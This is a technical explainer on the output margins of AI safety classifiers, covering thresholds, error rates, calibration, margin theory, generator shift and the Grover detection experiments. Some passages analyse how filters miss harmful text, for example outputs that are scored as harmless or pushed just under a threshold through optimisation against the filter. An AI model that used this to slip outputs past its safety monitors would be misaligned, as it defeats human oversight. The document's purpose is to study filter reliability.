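# Safety-classifier output margins and model scale

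## What an output margin is and how it determines a filter's errors

A safety filter is a classifier that sits between a generative model and its user. It gives each output a score, higher for text that is more likely to be harmful. The output margin is this score minus a set threshold. The filter blocks outputs with a margin of zero or more and lets the rest through, so a small change in score can reverse the decision when the margin is close to zero. When developers replace the model behind a filter with a larger or more capable one, the filter scores different text, and the margins may cluster around zero or move away from it. This shift determines how much harmful text the filter lets through and how much harmless text it blocks.

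### From prompt to block

*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes filtering in its simplest form. The generator, which is the model whose outputs need filtering, receives a prompt and writes an output y. The classifier computes a score t(y), and the system compares it with a threshold τ. If t(y) is at least τ, the user gets a refusal instead of y. The filter consists of the classifier, the threshold and the action, which here is the refusal.

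A filter can trigger actions other than a refusal. On Anthropic's Claude Fable models, most flagged requests go to a less capable model, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked outright, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A filter can also act before an answer is finished. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes one that re-scores the answer after every sentence and stops the generator once the probability of harm reaches the threshold. Each answer then has a series of margins, and the highest determines whether the filter stops it, so a long answer has more chances to be flagged, correctly or incorrectly.

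Suppose someone pastes in their blood test results and asks what a high reading means. Claude Fable 5 launched with a biology filter broad enough to catch questions like this, because the same model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends that choice and announces a retrained classifier, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. These classifiers check requests as well as outputs, but scores and thresholds work the same way for both.

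Many filters use a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for reviewing logged conversations. It returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm, and by default flags an item when any score reaches 0.5.

The alternative is a probe, a small classifier, sometimes just a logistic regression, that reads the generator's internal activations (the vectors of numbers the network computes as it processes text) instead of the text. The generator computes those vectors anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, and their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Their best arrangement uses the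 probe's verdict when its score is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and passes the case to a full language model when the score falls in between. With the language model handling about 8% of cases, the pair made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. The design works only if most scores lie far from the uncertain middle.

### The margin in log-odds

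Probabilities are an awkward scale for margins because they squash everything near 0 and 1. Log-odds stretch it out again. A probability p has log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), with the natural logarithm, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.88 becomes about 2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The output margin is then

m = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(τ/(1 − τ)).

At the common threshold of 0.5 the second term is zero and the margin is just the log-odds of harm.

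Log-odds are also the natural unit for guard models. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a guard produces a raw score, called a logit, for each of the words "safe" and "unsafe", and normalises the two to get a probability. The log-odds are the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" one. The guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a difference, but between log-likelihoods. It estimates how likely the text itself would be under each label, then subtracts the "safe" log-likelihood from the "unsafe" one, so a positive difference means unsafe.

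The output margin is different from two other things called margins. In learning theory, a margin is usually defined for a training example and measures how far the score for its correct label exceeds the best score for a wrong one. The generalisation bounds of margin theory use this training margin. Anthropic also uses "safety margin" for a band of very likely harmless content that its biology filter blocks out of caution.

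### Miss rate, false alarm rate and prevalence

A filter has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that it passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it blocks. Neither rate depends on the prevalence, which is the share of all the generator's outputs that are harmful before filtering. The leak rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful and pass the filter, equals the prevalence multiplied by the miss rate.

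When the condition a classifier tests for is rare, most of its positive results can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Al-Labadi, Evans and Liang (2022) work this out for medical tests in *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio*. If a test has a 5% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, half of its positive results are wrong when 5% of patients have the disease, and 84% are wrong when 1% have it. Violations in chat traffic are far rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its flagship model would break the harassment policy before any filter acts. In 100,000 turns, a filter with a 5% false alarm rate would block about 5,000 harmless turns and catch at most eight or nine violations.

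Operators therefore tend to fix a false alarm rate they can tolerate and accept the resulting miss rate, which depends on where the margins lie. Ovalle and colleagues compared classifiers on harmful requests, first at their default settings and then with each threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items. At the defaults, their guard scored 88.8% on F1, a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms, and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.5%. Under the 5% limit, the guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The researchers attribute this gap to reasoning models' scores clustering near 0 and 1. Harmful items and wrongly flagged safe ones then get nearly the same score, so a threshold high enough to exclude the safe items also excludes the harmful ones.

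AUROC is the usual way to grade a classifier without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful, but it combines performance across all thresholds, while an operator uses only one, so a high AUROC can hide many errors at that threshold. Al-Labadi and colleagues construct an example of a medical test with an AUROC of 0.99. At a prevalence of 2.5%, the cutoff that makes the fewest total errors misses 39% of sick people. At a prevalence of 1%, the cutoff with the fewest errors flags no one.

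### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. It groups verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. If every verdict carried 95% confidence and 80% were correct, the ECE would be 15%.

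Guard models are poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks, and the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on responses was 11.4%. Several widely used guards made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Calibration has improved a little since then. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 8.75% for their guard, compared with 13.84% for the recent Qwen3Guard.

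Poor calibration and poor separation are different faults, though. Doubling every log-odds score a guard produces changes its confidences, and therefore its calibration, but not its verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, its miss rate, its false alarm rate or its AUROC. Temperature scaling, one of the standard repairs that Liu and colleagues tested, can reverse such a change by dividing all the logits by one constant. An average margin of 4 under one filter may therefore be no better than an average margin of 2 under another. Raw margins can be compared across several generators under one fixed filter, but comparing filters requires some correction for the scale of their scores.

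Prevalence can also distort calibration. Lek and colleagues convert their score into a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless text are equally common, under which a score of 2 means an 88% chance of harm. If 1% of outputs are harmful, then by Bayes' rule the same score means a chance of about 7%.

### Two bell curves

A simple model connects margins to errors. Suppose the margins of harmful outputs follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ, and those of harmless outputs follow another bell curve further down. Statisticians call this the binormal model. The filter misses a harmful output when its margin is below zero, and the share of the harmful curve below zero is

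miss rate = Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, the miss rate is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. If the mean drops to 1.5, the rate rises to 6.7%. If the mean stays at 2 and the spread grows to 1.5, it rises to 9.1%. The typical harmful output in that last case is as far over the threshold as it ever was, and the filter still misses four times as many. A study that reports only average scores cannot detect this.

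The table adds harmless outputs, with a mean of −2 and a spread of 1 throughout, so the false alarm rate starts at 2.3%. The last column gives the false alarm rate after the operator lowers the threshold enough to bring misses back to 2.3%.

| Harmful margins: mean, spread | Miss rate | AUROC | False alarm rate once misses are back at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 2.3% |
| 1.5, 1 | 6.7% | 0.993 | 6.7% |
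| 2, 1.5 | 9.1% | 0.987 | 15.9% |

AUROC hardly changes, while the errors increase sharply. The last column also shows why the kind of change matters. If both curves had shifted down by half a unit, the operator could have restored the old error rates exactly by lowering the threshold by the same amount. When only the harmful curve shifts or widens, no threshold restores both rates.

In signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, d′ is the distance between the curves in units of their spread, and the criterion is the position of the cutoff. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the theory to 13 language models, treating each refusal as a judgment that the request was unsafe. All 13 refused more readily when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told them to prioritise refusing than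 when it told them to prioritise answering. Their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones changed much less, and not consistently. The study tested generators that refuse requests, not separate filters, but a filter's misses may likewise drop after some change only because the cutoff has moved, which also produces more false alarms.

Real margins don't follow a bell curve this neatly, and the misses come from the tail, where a bell curve is least reliable. If 95% of harmful outputs follow the first row of the table and the other 5% are of a kind that the classifier scores as harmless, with a mean margin of −2, the overall miss rate is 7.0%. Moving the recognisable 95% further above the threshold cannot bring that rate below about 4.9%.

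### A safer generator can leak more

The number of harmful outputs that get past a filter depends on their prevalence as well as the miss rate. If a generator produces a million outputs, 1% of them harmful, with margins as in the first row, the filter misses 2.3% of the 10,000 harmful outputs, or about 228. A newer generator is much safer by the usual measure, with only 0.3% harmful outputs, but their margins are as in the last row. In a million outputs, the filter misses 9.1% of the 3,000 harmful ones, or about 274.

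The newer model misbehaves less than a third as often as the older one, but the system around it leaks 20% more. This isn't inevitable, since with the old miss rate the newer model would have leaked about 68 instead of 274. Testing the generator alone measures prevalence, and testing the filter on old data measures the old miss rate, so multiplying the two results gives 68 and underestimates the leaks.

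### What "scale" can mean

Claims about scale and filters conflate at least four changes. First, the generator can grow, which changes the text that the same classifier scores. Second, the classifier can grow, which changes the scores that the same text receives. Third, the representation that a probe reads can change, and if the probe reads the generator's own activations, this happens whenever the generator changes. Fourth, developers can train the generator harder against a filter, which can push its outputs' scores to just under the threshold, whatever the size of either model.

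Representation depends on more than size, and it can vary between layers of the same network. Ovalle and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of a 32-layer model and found that those at layer 18 beat those at the end. On responses, the layer 18 probes scored 0.619 and the final ones 0.512, measured by a version of AUROC limited to false alarm rates below 10%.

Size, capability and post-training can also vary separately. Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Ball and Haupt used a language model to rate the harmfulness of four generators' outputs that passed the same filter. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average fell with size, from 0.27 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.19 at 7 billion and 0.14 at 14 billion. Gemma-2-9B, from a different developer, scored 0.07 despite being smaller than the largest Qwen model,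 so differences in training outweighed the difference in size.

Capability is no better as a stand-in for safety. OpenAI tested the three GPT-5.6 models without filters on difficult conversations. The flagship, Sol, avoided disallowed gore more often than the cheaper Terra and Luna (0.71 against 0.60 and 0.59), but did slightly worse than both on hate and extremism. OpenAI forecast about the same overall rate of violations in ordinary traffic for Sol as for the previous flagship, GPT-5.5. Successive products are also hard to compare because their filters change along with the models. OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, and with GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read activations.

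### Wider or narrower margins

Margins could plausibly widen or narrow as models get stronger. They would widen if a stronger model follows its safety training more exactly, because it may then refuse cleanly or help with something plainly harmless, and write less of the half-compliant text that is hard to classify. They would also widen if the model, when it does comply with a harmful request, does so fully and in plain words. OpenAI reports a change in this direction for GPT-6 Astra, which answers unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. But this result describes the model's answers and doesn't show how a filter would score them, so the margins could still widen or narrow.

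However, a stronger model can write text whose harm lies in technical detail or context, or mix harmful material into a mostly legitimate answer. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber requests already closely resemble ordinary defensive work. Expert answers to the two kinds of request may be just as similar. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) shows harmful images that evaded every moderation system it tested. It predicts that the risk will grow as generators improve, but does not measure such a trend.

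Margins may not move the same way for every filter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) took responses from eight language models to the same 6,795 harmful queries and counted how often a guard reversed its verdict on a response when retrieved documents accompanied the query. Small margins would produce reversals like these. Among the eight models, gemma-7b-it's responses led to the fewest reversals by Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, but the most by GPT-oss-20B.

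## What margin theory says about larger classifiers

Long before chatbots had safety filters, learning theorists studied margins to explain why some very large classifiers make few mistakes on new data, even though they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. They studied the training margin, which is different from a filter's output margin. Their theory is fairly informative about the size of a filter's classifier, but it offers almost nothing about the size of the generator, because a new generator breaks the assumption that the theory rests on.

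### A thousand trees against five

The puzzle came from boosting, a method that builds one classifier out of many small ones. It trains decision trees one after another, each concentrating on the examples that the earlier trees' combined vote gets wrong or nearly wrong. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the trees. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, ran it on a letter-recognition dataset where a single tree got 13.8% of test examples wrong. With five trees, the vote got every training example right and 8.4% of test examples wrong. With 1,000 trees, which together had more than two million nodes, the test error fell to 3.1%, even though adding trees beyond the first five should only have led to overfitting.

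The training error couldn't fall any further, but the votes had become more lopsided. Schapire and colleagues scale the trees' weights to sum to one, so each example has a margin between −1 and 1. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from about 7.7% after five rounds to zero after 100.

They then proved that this matters. Take n training examples and a finite set H of trees to choose from. With high probability, for every margin level θ above zero,

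test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + C · √(log n · log|H| / (n θ²)),

where C is a constant and a small term for the confidence level is left out. The number of trees in the vote appears nowhere.

The proof replaces the big vote with a small one, cast by N trees drawn at random in proportion to their weights. The chance that their average vote on an example exceeds the big vote's weighted average by more than θ/2 is at most e^(−Nθ²/8). Bringing that chance down to 1% takes about 150 trees when θ is 0.5 and about 3,700 when θ is 0.1. So a huge vote with large margins is nearly the same classifier as a small vote, and a small vote has fewer ways to overfit. Schapire and colleagues admit that their bounds are too loose to predict actual error rates, but the bounds do explain why the curve kept falling.

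### The bound for neural networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a result of the same shape for deep networks. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every margin level γ above zero,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ · R · ln W / (γ n) + √(ln(1/δ) / n) ).

Anyone with the training data can calculate the share of low-margin examples. These are the examples the network gets wrong, whose margins are negative or zero, and those it gets right only narrowly.

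The rest of the bound accounts for fitting the network to a finite sample. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all the inputs, so it grows roughly as √n. Dividing it by n gives a quantity that falls as 1/√n, so four times as much data roughly halves it. The margin level γ is in the denominator, so raising it shrinks this term but leaves more training examples with margins below γ. The bound holds for every γ at once, so one can choose the γ that makes it tightest. The δ term accounts for the risk of an unlucky sample.

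The remaining terms, W and R, reflect the size of the network. W is the width of the widest layer, and it enters only through its logarithm. R is the spectral complexity, and its main component is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most that its weights can stretch any input. R also includes a correction factor that depends on how far the weights are from a chosen reference point, often zero.

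The bound does not directly penalize parameter count, but a larger network can still get a weaker guarantee if its R is larger. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, ten layers give a product of 1,024 and twenty layers give more than a million. The deeper network gets a better guarantee only if its margins grow by more than R does, or if its layers need much smaller spectral norms. The theorem does not show that either will happen. Bartlett and colleagues also list as an open problem whether ordinary training finds networks with large margins.

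### Doubling every score

Doubling the weights in a classifier's last layer doubles all its margins without changing a decision, just as doubling a guard's log-odds does. A bound that used raw margins would still improve, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that such a bound therefore cannot be valid. Multiplying the weights by a large enough constant would shrink the complexity term towards zero for any network that fits its training data, including one that has memorised random labels. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues uses the normalised margin, which is the raw margin divided by R‖X‖/n. Doubling the last layer also doubles R (with zero as the reference point), so the normalised margin stays the same.

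Bartlett and colleagues showed the difference by training AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it once with the true labels and once with random ones, which a network can only memorise. The raw margins of the two networks looked much alike, but after normalisation, the network trained on random labels had margins much closer to zero. Normalisation also removed a drift during training, so the margins settled down even though the weights kept growing.

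Dividing by R doesn't work very well, though, because R is enormous. Lyu, Wang and Zhou (2018), in *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution*, found that the product of spectral norms makes such bounds orders of magnitude worse in practice than the classical ones based on counting. Their own bound uses λ, the ratio of the margins' standard deviation to their mean, which doesn't change when all the scores double. The bound grows with (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), multiplied by a measure of how strongly noise in one layer disturbs later ones. If the mean margin is 2, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 raises (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) from 3 to 7.

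This is the inverse of the ratio that set the miss rate in the two-bell-curve model, where the same change in spread raised misses from 2.3% to 9.1%. Lyu and colleagues reached it from training margins, using very different mathematics. In both cases, a higher average margin does not help if the spread grows faster.

### Do margins predict anything?

Margins can help predict how well a network generalises even when the bound based on them is loose. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, tested whether margins predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. They show three networks that all had close to 100% training accuracy but scored 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1% on test data. The networks with higher test accuracy had generally larger normalised margins.

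The margin here is a distance, namely how far an example would have to move before the network changed its mind. Nobody can compute that exactly for a deep network, so Jiang and colleagues pretend that the scores are linear near the example:

distance ≈ (f_i − f_j) / ‖∇f_i − ∇f_j‖.

The numerator is the gap between the score of the correct class i and that of the highest-scoring other class j. The denominator is how fast that gap can close as the example moves. They measure this ratio at the input and at three hidden layers, each time considering movement in that layer's activations. They then divide by the overall spread of those activations, because multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant would otherwise change the measured margin without changing any decision.

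Jiang and colleagues summarise each layer's distribution of distances with five numbers (the median, the quartiles and two markers for the tails), which makes 20 numbers per network. They take the logarithms of these numbers and use them to predict the gap with a linear regression. They trained 756 networks, varying width, regularisation, normalisation and other settings. The table gives adjusted R², where 1 is a perfect fit, except in the last column, which gives plain R² on networks left out of the regression.

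| Networks | Number | Range of the gap | All four layers | Without normalisation | Best single layer | Left-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 1–35% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 6–13.5% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 1–75% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

These are very good predictions. On the convolutional networks, the normalised output margins of Bartlett and colleagues reached only about 0.72. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a filter from its scores alone, since many filters report only an output score. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) reviews later comparisons and similarly concludes that measures based on output margins generally predict poorly.

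Jiang and colleagues changed many settings at once, so their regression doesn't isolate the effect of size. Mouton isolated it by varying only the width of his networks. He trained networks with a single hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10. For 10,000 training images per network, he then searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would move the image to the decision boundary. The size of that change is an input margin, a distance in pixel space, not a difference in scores or a filter's output margin.

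The average margin tended to rise with network width throughout, and accuracy on new images rose with it. Most of the margin distributions had a long tail of very large values, and they flattened as the networks grew, so the average gives little information about the examples closest to the boundary.

Mouton also spoiled some of the training data, in two different ways:

- **Wrong labels**, on 20% of the digits or 10% of the photographs. These examples had small margins, and they also dragged down the margins of the correctly labelled images around them, at every network size. A "3" with the label "8" sits among other 3s, and the network has to squeeze a boundary in between.
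- **Pure noise** in place of the image, with the label kept. The noise images had small margins too, but they hardly affected the clean images once the networks were large.

The noise result is the odder of the two because the digit-sized noise images were very far from every other training image, which left plenty of room for a wide margin. Mouton guesses that nothing in training pushes the boundary further away once the network has memorised such an example. If something similar happens in safety classifiers, mislabelled training data would also reduce the margins of correctly labelled examples, and a strange text wouldn't get a wide margin just because it was far from everything else.

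Even the link between input margins and accuracy is unreliable. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) tested this link on a benchmark of 550 image networks, and ordinary input margins failed to predict generalisation on most of the tasks. The nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images don't vary, such as a change to the border pixels of a digit, which are black in all the training data. When the researchers searched for the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most, the margins predicted generalisation well. Distance to the boundary seems to matter mainly in directions in which real data vary.

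### Bigger networks, more confidence

A large margin also means high confidence, and larger networks can be overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer image network from the 1990s with a 110-layer one. The older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, while the newer network was more accurate but far too confident. In the paper's experiments, extra depth and width tended to make calibration worse even as errors fell. The paper's explanation fits the doubling example. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by inflating its scores. Temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration.

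Larger models aren't necessarily more overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image models of the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that calibration worsened less with size than in earlier generations. Size and the amount of pretraining didn't fully explain the difference, so architecture probably played a large part. The overconfidence of guard models may have similar causes, but neither paper tested such models.

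### Margins in language models

Margins in language models are a closer comparison for guard models than margins in image networks. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) measured the gap between the scores of the two highest-scoring next tokens (words or pieces of words) at every position in a set of Wikipedia text. He used six older models, three with 124 to 160 million parameters and three with 1 to 1.5 billion.

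The median gap was 0.49 to 0.54 in the small models and 0.55 to 0.64 in the larger ones. The interquartile range also grew, but the 5th percentile stayed between about 0.04 and 0.06 in all six models. Mabrok interprets this to mean that easy predictions get easier with scale while others stay hard, because some sentences can continue in several ways.

If safety classifiers behaved like this, a larger one would have wider margins on average, but its margins would be just as narrow on the borderline cases, where the errors come from. The evidence for this analogy is weaker than it looks, because Mabrok's margins are raw score gaps with no normalisation. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, every percentile he reports rises by between 15% and 23%, roughly as if all the scores had been multiplied by 1.2. Rescaling alone could explain nearly all of the change in that family. The OPT and Pythia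 families don't fit such a simple rescaling, so some of the change in the shape of their margin distributions may be real.

The gap between the top two tokens also doesn't depend on which token is right, so a model that is confidently wrong gets a large margin. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) uses a definition closer to the theory, which is the score of the correct token minus the highest score of any other token. It computes this margin on held-out examples for models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. *MARS* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, addresses the scale problem by using the ratio of the top two scores instead of their difference.

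Some guarantees for language models do improve with size, though they don't come from margins. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied the Pythia models, using checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Its bound depends on the number of parameters per token, how much the loss varies from token to token, and how much accuracy the model loses when its weights are compressed. The first is constant by design. The other two fall as the models grow, so the bound tightens. The variation in loss falls roughly as one over the square root of the parameter count, towards a floor of 0.27.

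The bound is also much more realistic than most. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), and the bound allows a loss about 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing would give about 11. But the bound covers only next-token prediction in contexts from the training distribution. A guard model is trained further on labelled examples and is judged by whether it picks the right label.

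Reward models are closer to that. They score a generator's answers by how much people would prefer them, and developers use the scores in training. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proves a margin bound for reward models. If all the margins equal m, the bound's complexity term falls as 1/(m√n), as in the older theory. However, the proof covers only linear reward functions, and the paper presents it as intuition for its method, not as a guarantee.

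### What happens when the generator changes

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues holds for any data distribution, provided that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same one. A filter's operator breaks that condition by replacing the generator, because the classifier was trained on text from older models and now scores text from a new one.

Some guarantee survives if the new text is not too different. Call the old generator's distribution of outputs P and the new one's Q, and let E be the set of outputs on which the filter decides wrongly. (An "output" here includes its prompt and its correct label.) The filter itself stays fixed, so its error was P(E) and is now Q(E). The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of outputs. E is one such set, and therefore

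Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV.

With an old error of 1% and a total variation (TV) distance of 0.2, the new error is at most 21%. That bound is already weak, and realistic distances are probably much larger. TV also determines how well the two generators can be told apart. If a fair coin flip decides which one writes a text, the best possible detector identifies it correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2. So if any detector is right 95% of the time, TV is at least 0.9, and the bound on the filter's error is at least 91%. A detector's failure is only weak evidence that TV is small, since a better detector might succeed.

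The alternative is to limit how much more likely any single output can become. Suppose no output is more than B times as likely under the new generator as under the old one. Adding up the probabilities of all the outputs in E gives

Q(E) ≤ B · P(E).

If the old error is 1% and B = 10, the new error is at most 10%. It reaches 10% when the new generator has shifted towards exactly the texts the filter gets wrong.

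Small differences per token compound quickly over a long text. If each token of an answer is just 1% more likely under the new generator, a 500-token answer is about 145 times more likely. B is infinite if the new generator writes anything that the old one never could, which is roughly what people mean by a more capable model. If such outputs make up a share ε of the new text, we can exclude them from B and count them all as errors, and the bound becomes B · P(E) + ε.

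This example applies the two inequalities to harmful outputs only, so "error" means a miss. In the earlier case, the filter easily recognises 95% of harmful outputs and scores the other 5%, the deceptive ones, as harmless, for a miss rate of 7.0%. If a new generator makes 20% of its harmful outputs deceptive, four times the earlier share, then B is 4 and TV is 0.15. The likelihood bound is 28%, the TV bound is 22%, and the true miss rate is 21.4%. If the new generator instead made only 1% of its harmful outputs deceptive, the miss rate would fall to 3.2%. The classifier, its training data and its training margins are the same in all three cases.

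These bounds should be applied to harmful outputs separately, because the margin theorems bound total error, which combines misses and false alarms according to the proportions of harmful and harmless examples in the training data. If 5% of the examples are harmful, a classifier with a total error of 1% could still miss 20% of them.

Margins can protect against a change of generator under one further assumption. Suppose the old and new outputs can be paired so that the two in each pair have the same correct label and scores that differ by at most s. If an old output was on the right side of the threshold by more than s, its partner is also on the right side. The new error rate is therefore at most the share of old outputs that were wrong or within s of being wrong. With a mean margin of 2, a spread of 1 and s = 0.5, that share is 6.7%. Bartlett and colleagues saw the effect with photographs,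 where random noise changed the label of 5.86% of the lowest-margin images and only 0.04% of high-margin ones.

The assumption is hard to defend for text. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after noise is added, but a new generator doesn't write slightly perturbed versions of the old one's answers. It may write a working exploit where the old one wrote a broken one, and there may be no harmful old output near it.

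Putting the bound for neural networks together with the total variation inequality gives

new error ≤ (share of low-margin training examples) + (complexity term) + TV.

A larger classifier can lower the share of low-margin examples, and Mouton's experiments suggest that it often will. It may also raise or lower the complexity term, and what matters is the sum of the two. Classifier size doesn't affect TV, which depends only on the two generators. The generator's parameter count isn't in the formula. A model ten times larger than its predecessor could in principle produce text with nearly the same distribution, and different post-training could change the distribution almost entirely without changing the model's size. Predicting filter errors from generator size therefore requires an assumption about how the text changes as generators grow, which margin theory doesn't supply.

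## Grover: detectors and text generators of three sizes

Margin theory does not predict how a generator's text changes as the generator grows. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) measured how that change affected detectors, which are classifiers that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is harmful. They trained Grover, a family of language models, to write news articles from a headline, a date and the name of a website. They then turned the same models into detectors and tested each size of detector against each size of generator.

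### Nine pairings

Grover comes in three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For each pairing of detector and generator, Zellers and colleagues trained the detector on 5,000 human-written articles and 5,000 from the generator, then tested it on 8,000 new articles, half of them machine-written. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

How easy an article is to detect also depends on how the generator picks its words. Grover uses nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable next tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to a chosen p, and draws from those. The researchers tried six values of p between 0.9 and 1 for each pairing and reported the one that was hardest for the detector in validation.

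The table gives the detectors' accuracy, with the separation between the two score distributions in brackets.

| Detector | 124M generator | 355M generator | 1.5B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 90.0% (2.56) | 79.4% (1.64) | 71.3% (1.12) |
| 355M | 98.7% (4.45) | 91.0% (2.68) | 79.5% (1.65) |
| 1.5B | 99.8% (5.76) | 98.7% (4.45) | 91.6% (2.76) |

The separations come from the model with two bell curves. If the curves for human and machine articles have the same spread, lie d spreads apart and have the threshold midway between them, a share Φ(−d/2) of each falls on the wrong side. Therefore

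accuracy = Φ(d/2).

For the smallest detector, d falls by more than half, from 2.56 to 1.12, as the generator grows. Accuracy drops from 90.0% to 71.3%, but the effect on a filter would be more severe. At these values of d, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss 18% of the smallest generator's articles, 50% of the middle one's and 70% of the largest one's.

The separation depends on the difference in size between detector and generator, and hardly at all on their absolute sizes. It is 2.6 to 2.8 when the two models are the same size, about 1.65 when the generator is one size larger, and 4.45 when the detector is one size larger. Three sizes with unequal steps between them (a factor of 2.9, then 4.2) are too few to establish a general law. The separation of 5.76 is also very rough, because an accuracy of 99.8% means about 16 errors in 8,000 articles.

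The researchers retrained these detectors for each generator, an advantage that a filter usually lacks after a model upgrade. The smallest detector's accuracy still fell to 71.3% against the largest generator, even though it had been trained on 5,000 examples of that generator's text.

### Two articles at once

Zellers and colleagues also tested detectors on pairs of articles with the same headline and other details, one written by a person and one by Grover. A detector was correct if it gave Grover's article the higher machine score. The smallest detector was correct for 97.0%, 88.5% and 80.8% of pairs with the smallest, middle and largest generators, well above its accuracy on single articles. The researchers suggest that detectors' predictions are poorly calibrated.

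The bell curves offer a more ordinary explanation for the gap. The difference between two independent scores, one from each class, has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the detector orders them correctly with probability Φ(d/√2), which is also its AUROC. With the separations from the first test, this probability is 96.5%, 87.7% and 78.7%. Most of the gap would therefore exist even with a perfectly placed threshold.

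BERT-Base, a model of about the same size that reads text in both directions, needs another explanation. It scored 67.2% on single articles by the largest generator. The formula predicts 73.6% on pairs, but BERT-Base scored 84.7%. Its threshold may have been badly placed, or its scores may have varied a lot with the subject of the article, which pairing cancels out. A safety filter can't benefit from pairing, since it has no matching harmless text to compare with the output it judges.

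### The missing tail

Sampling leaves traces in the text at every value of p. At p = 1, the generator occasionally draws a very improbable token. Its training included only human text, not continuations of its own improbable tokens, so the article drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. A lower p limits this drift but excludes the least probable tokens, which human writers do use.

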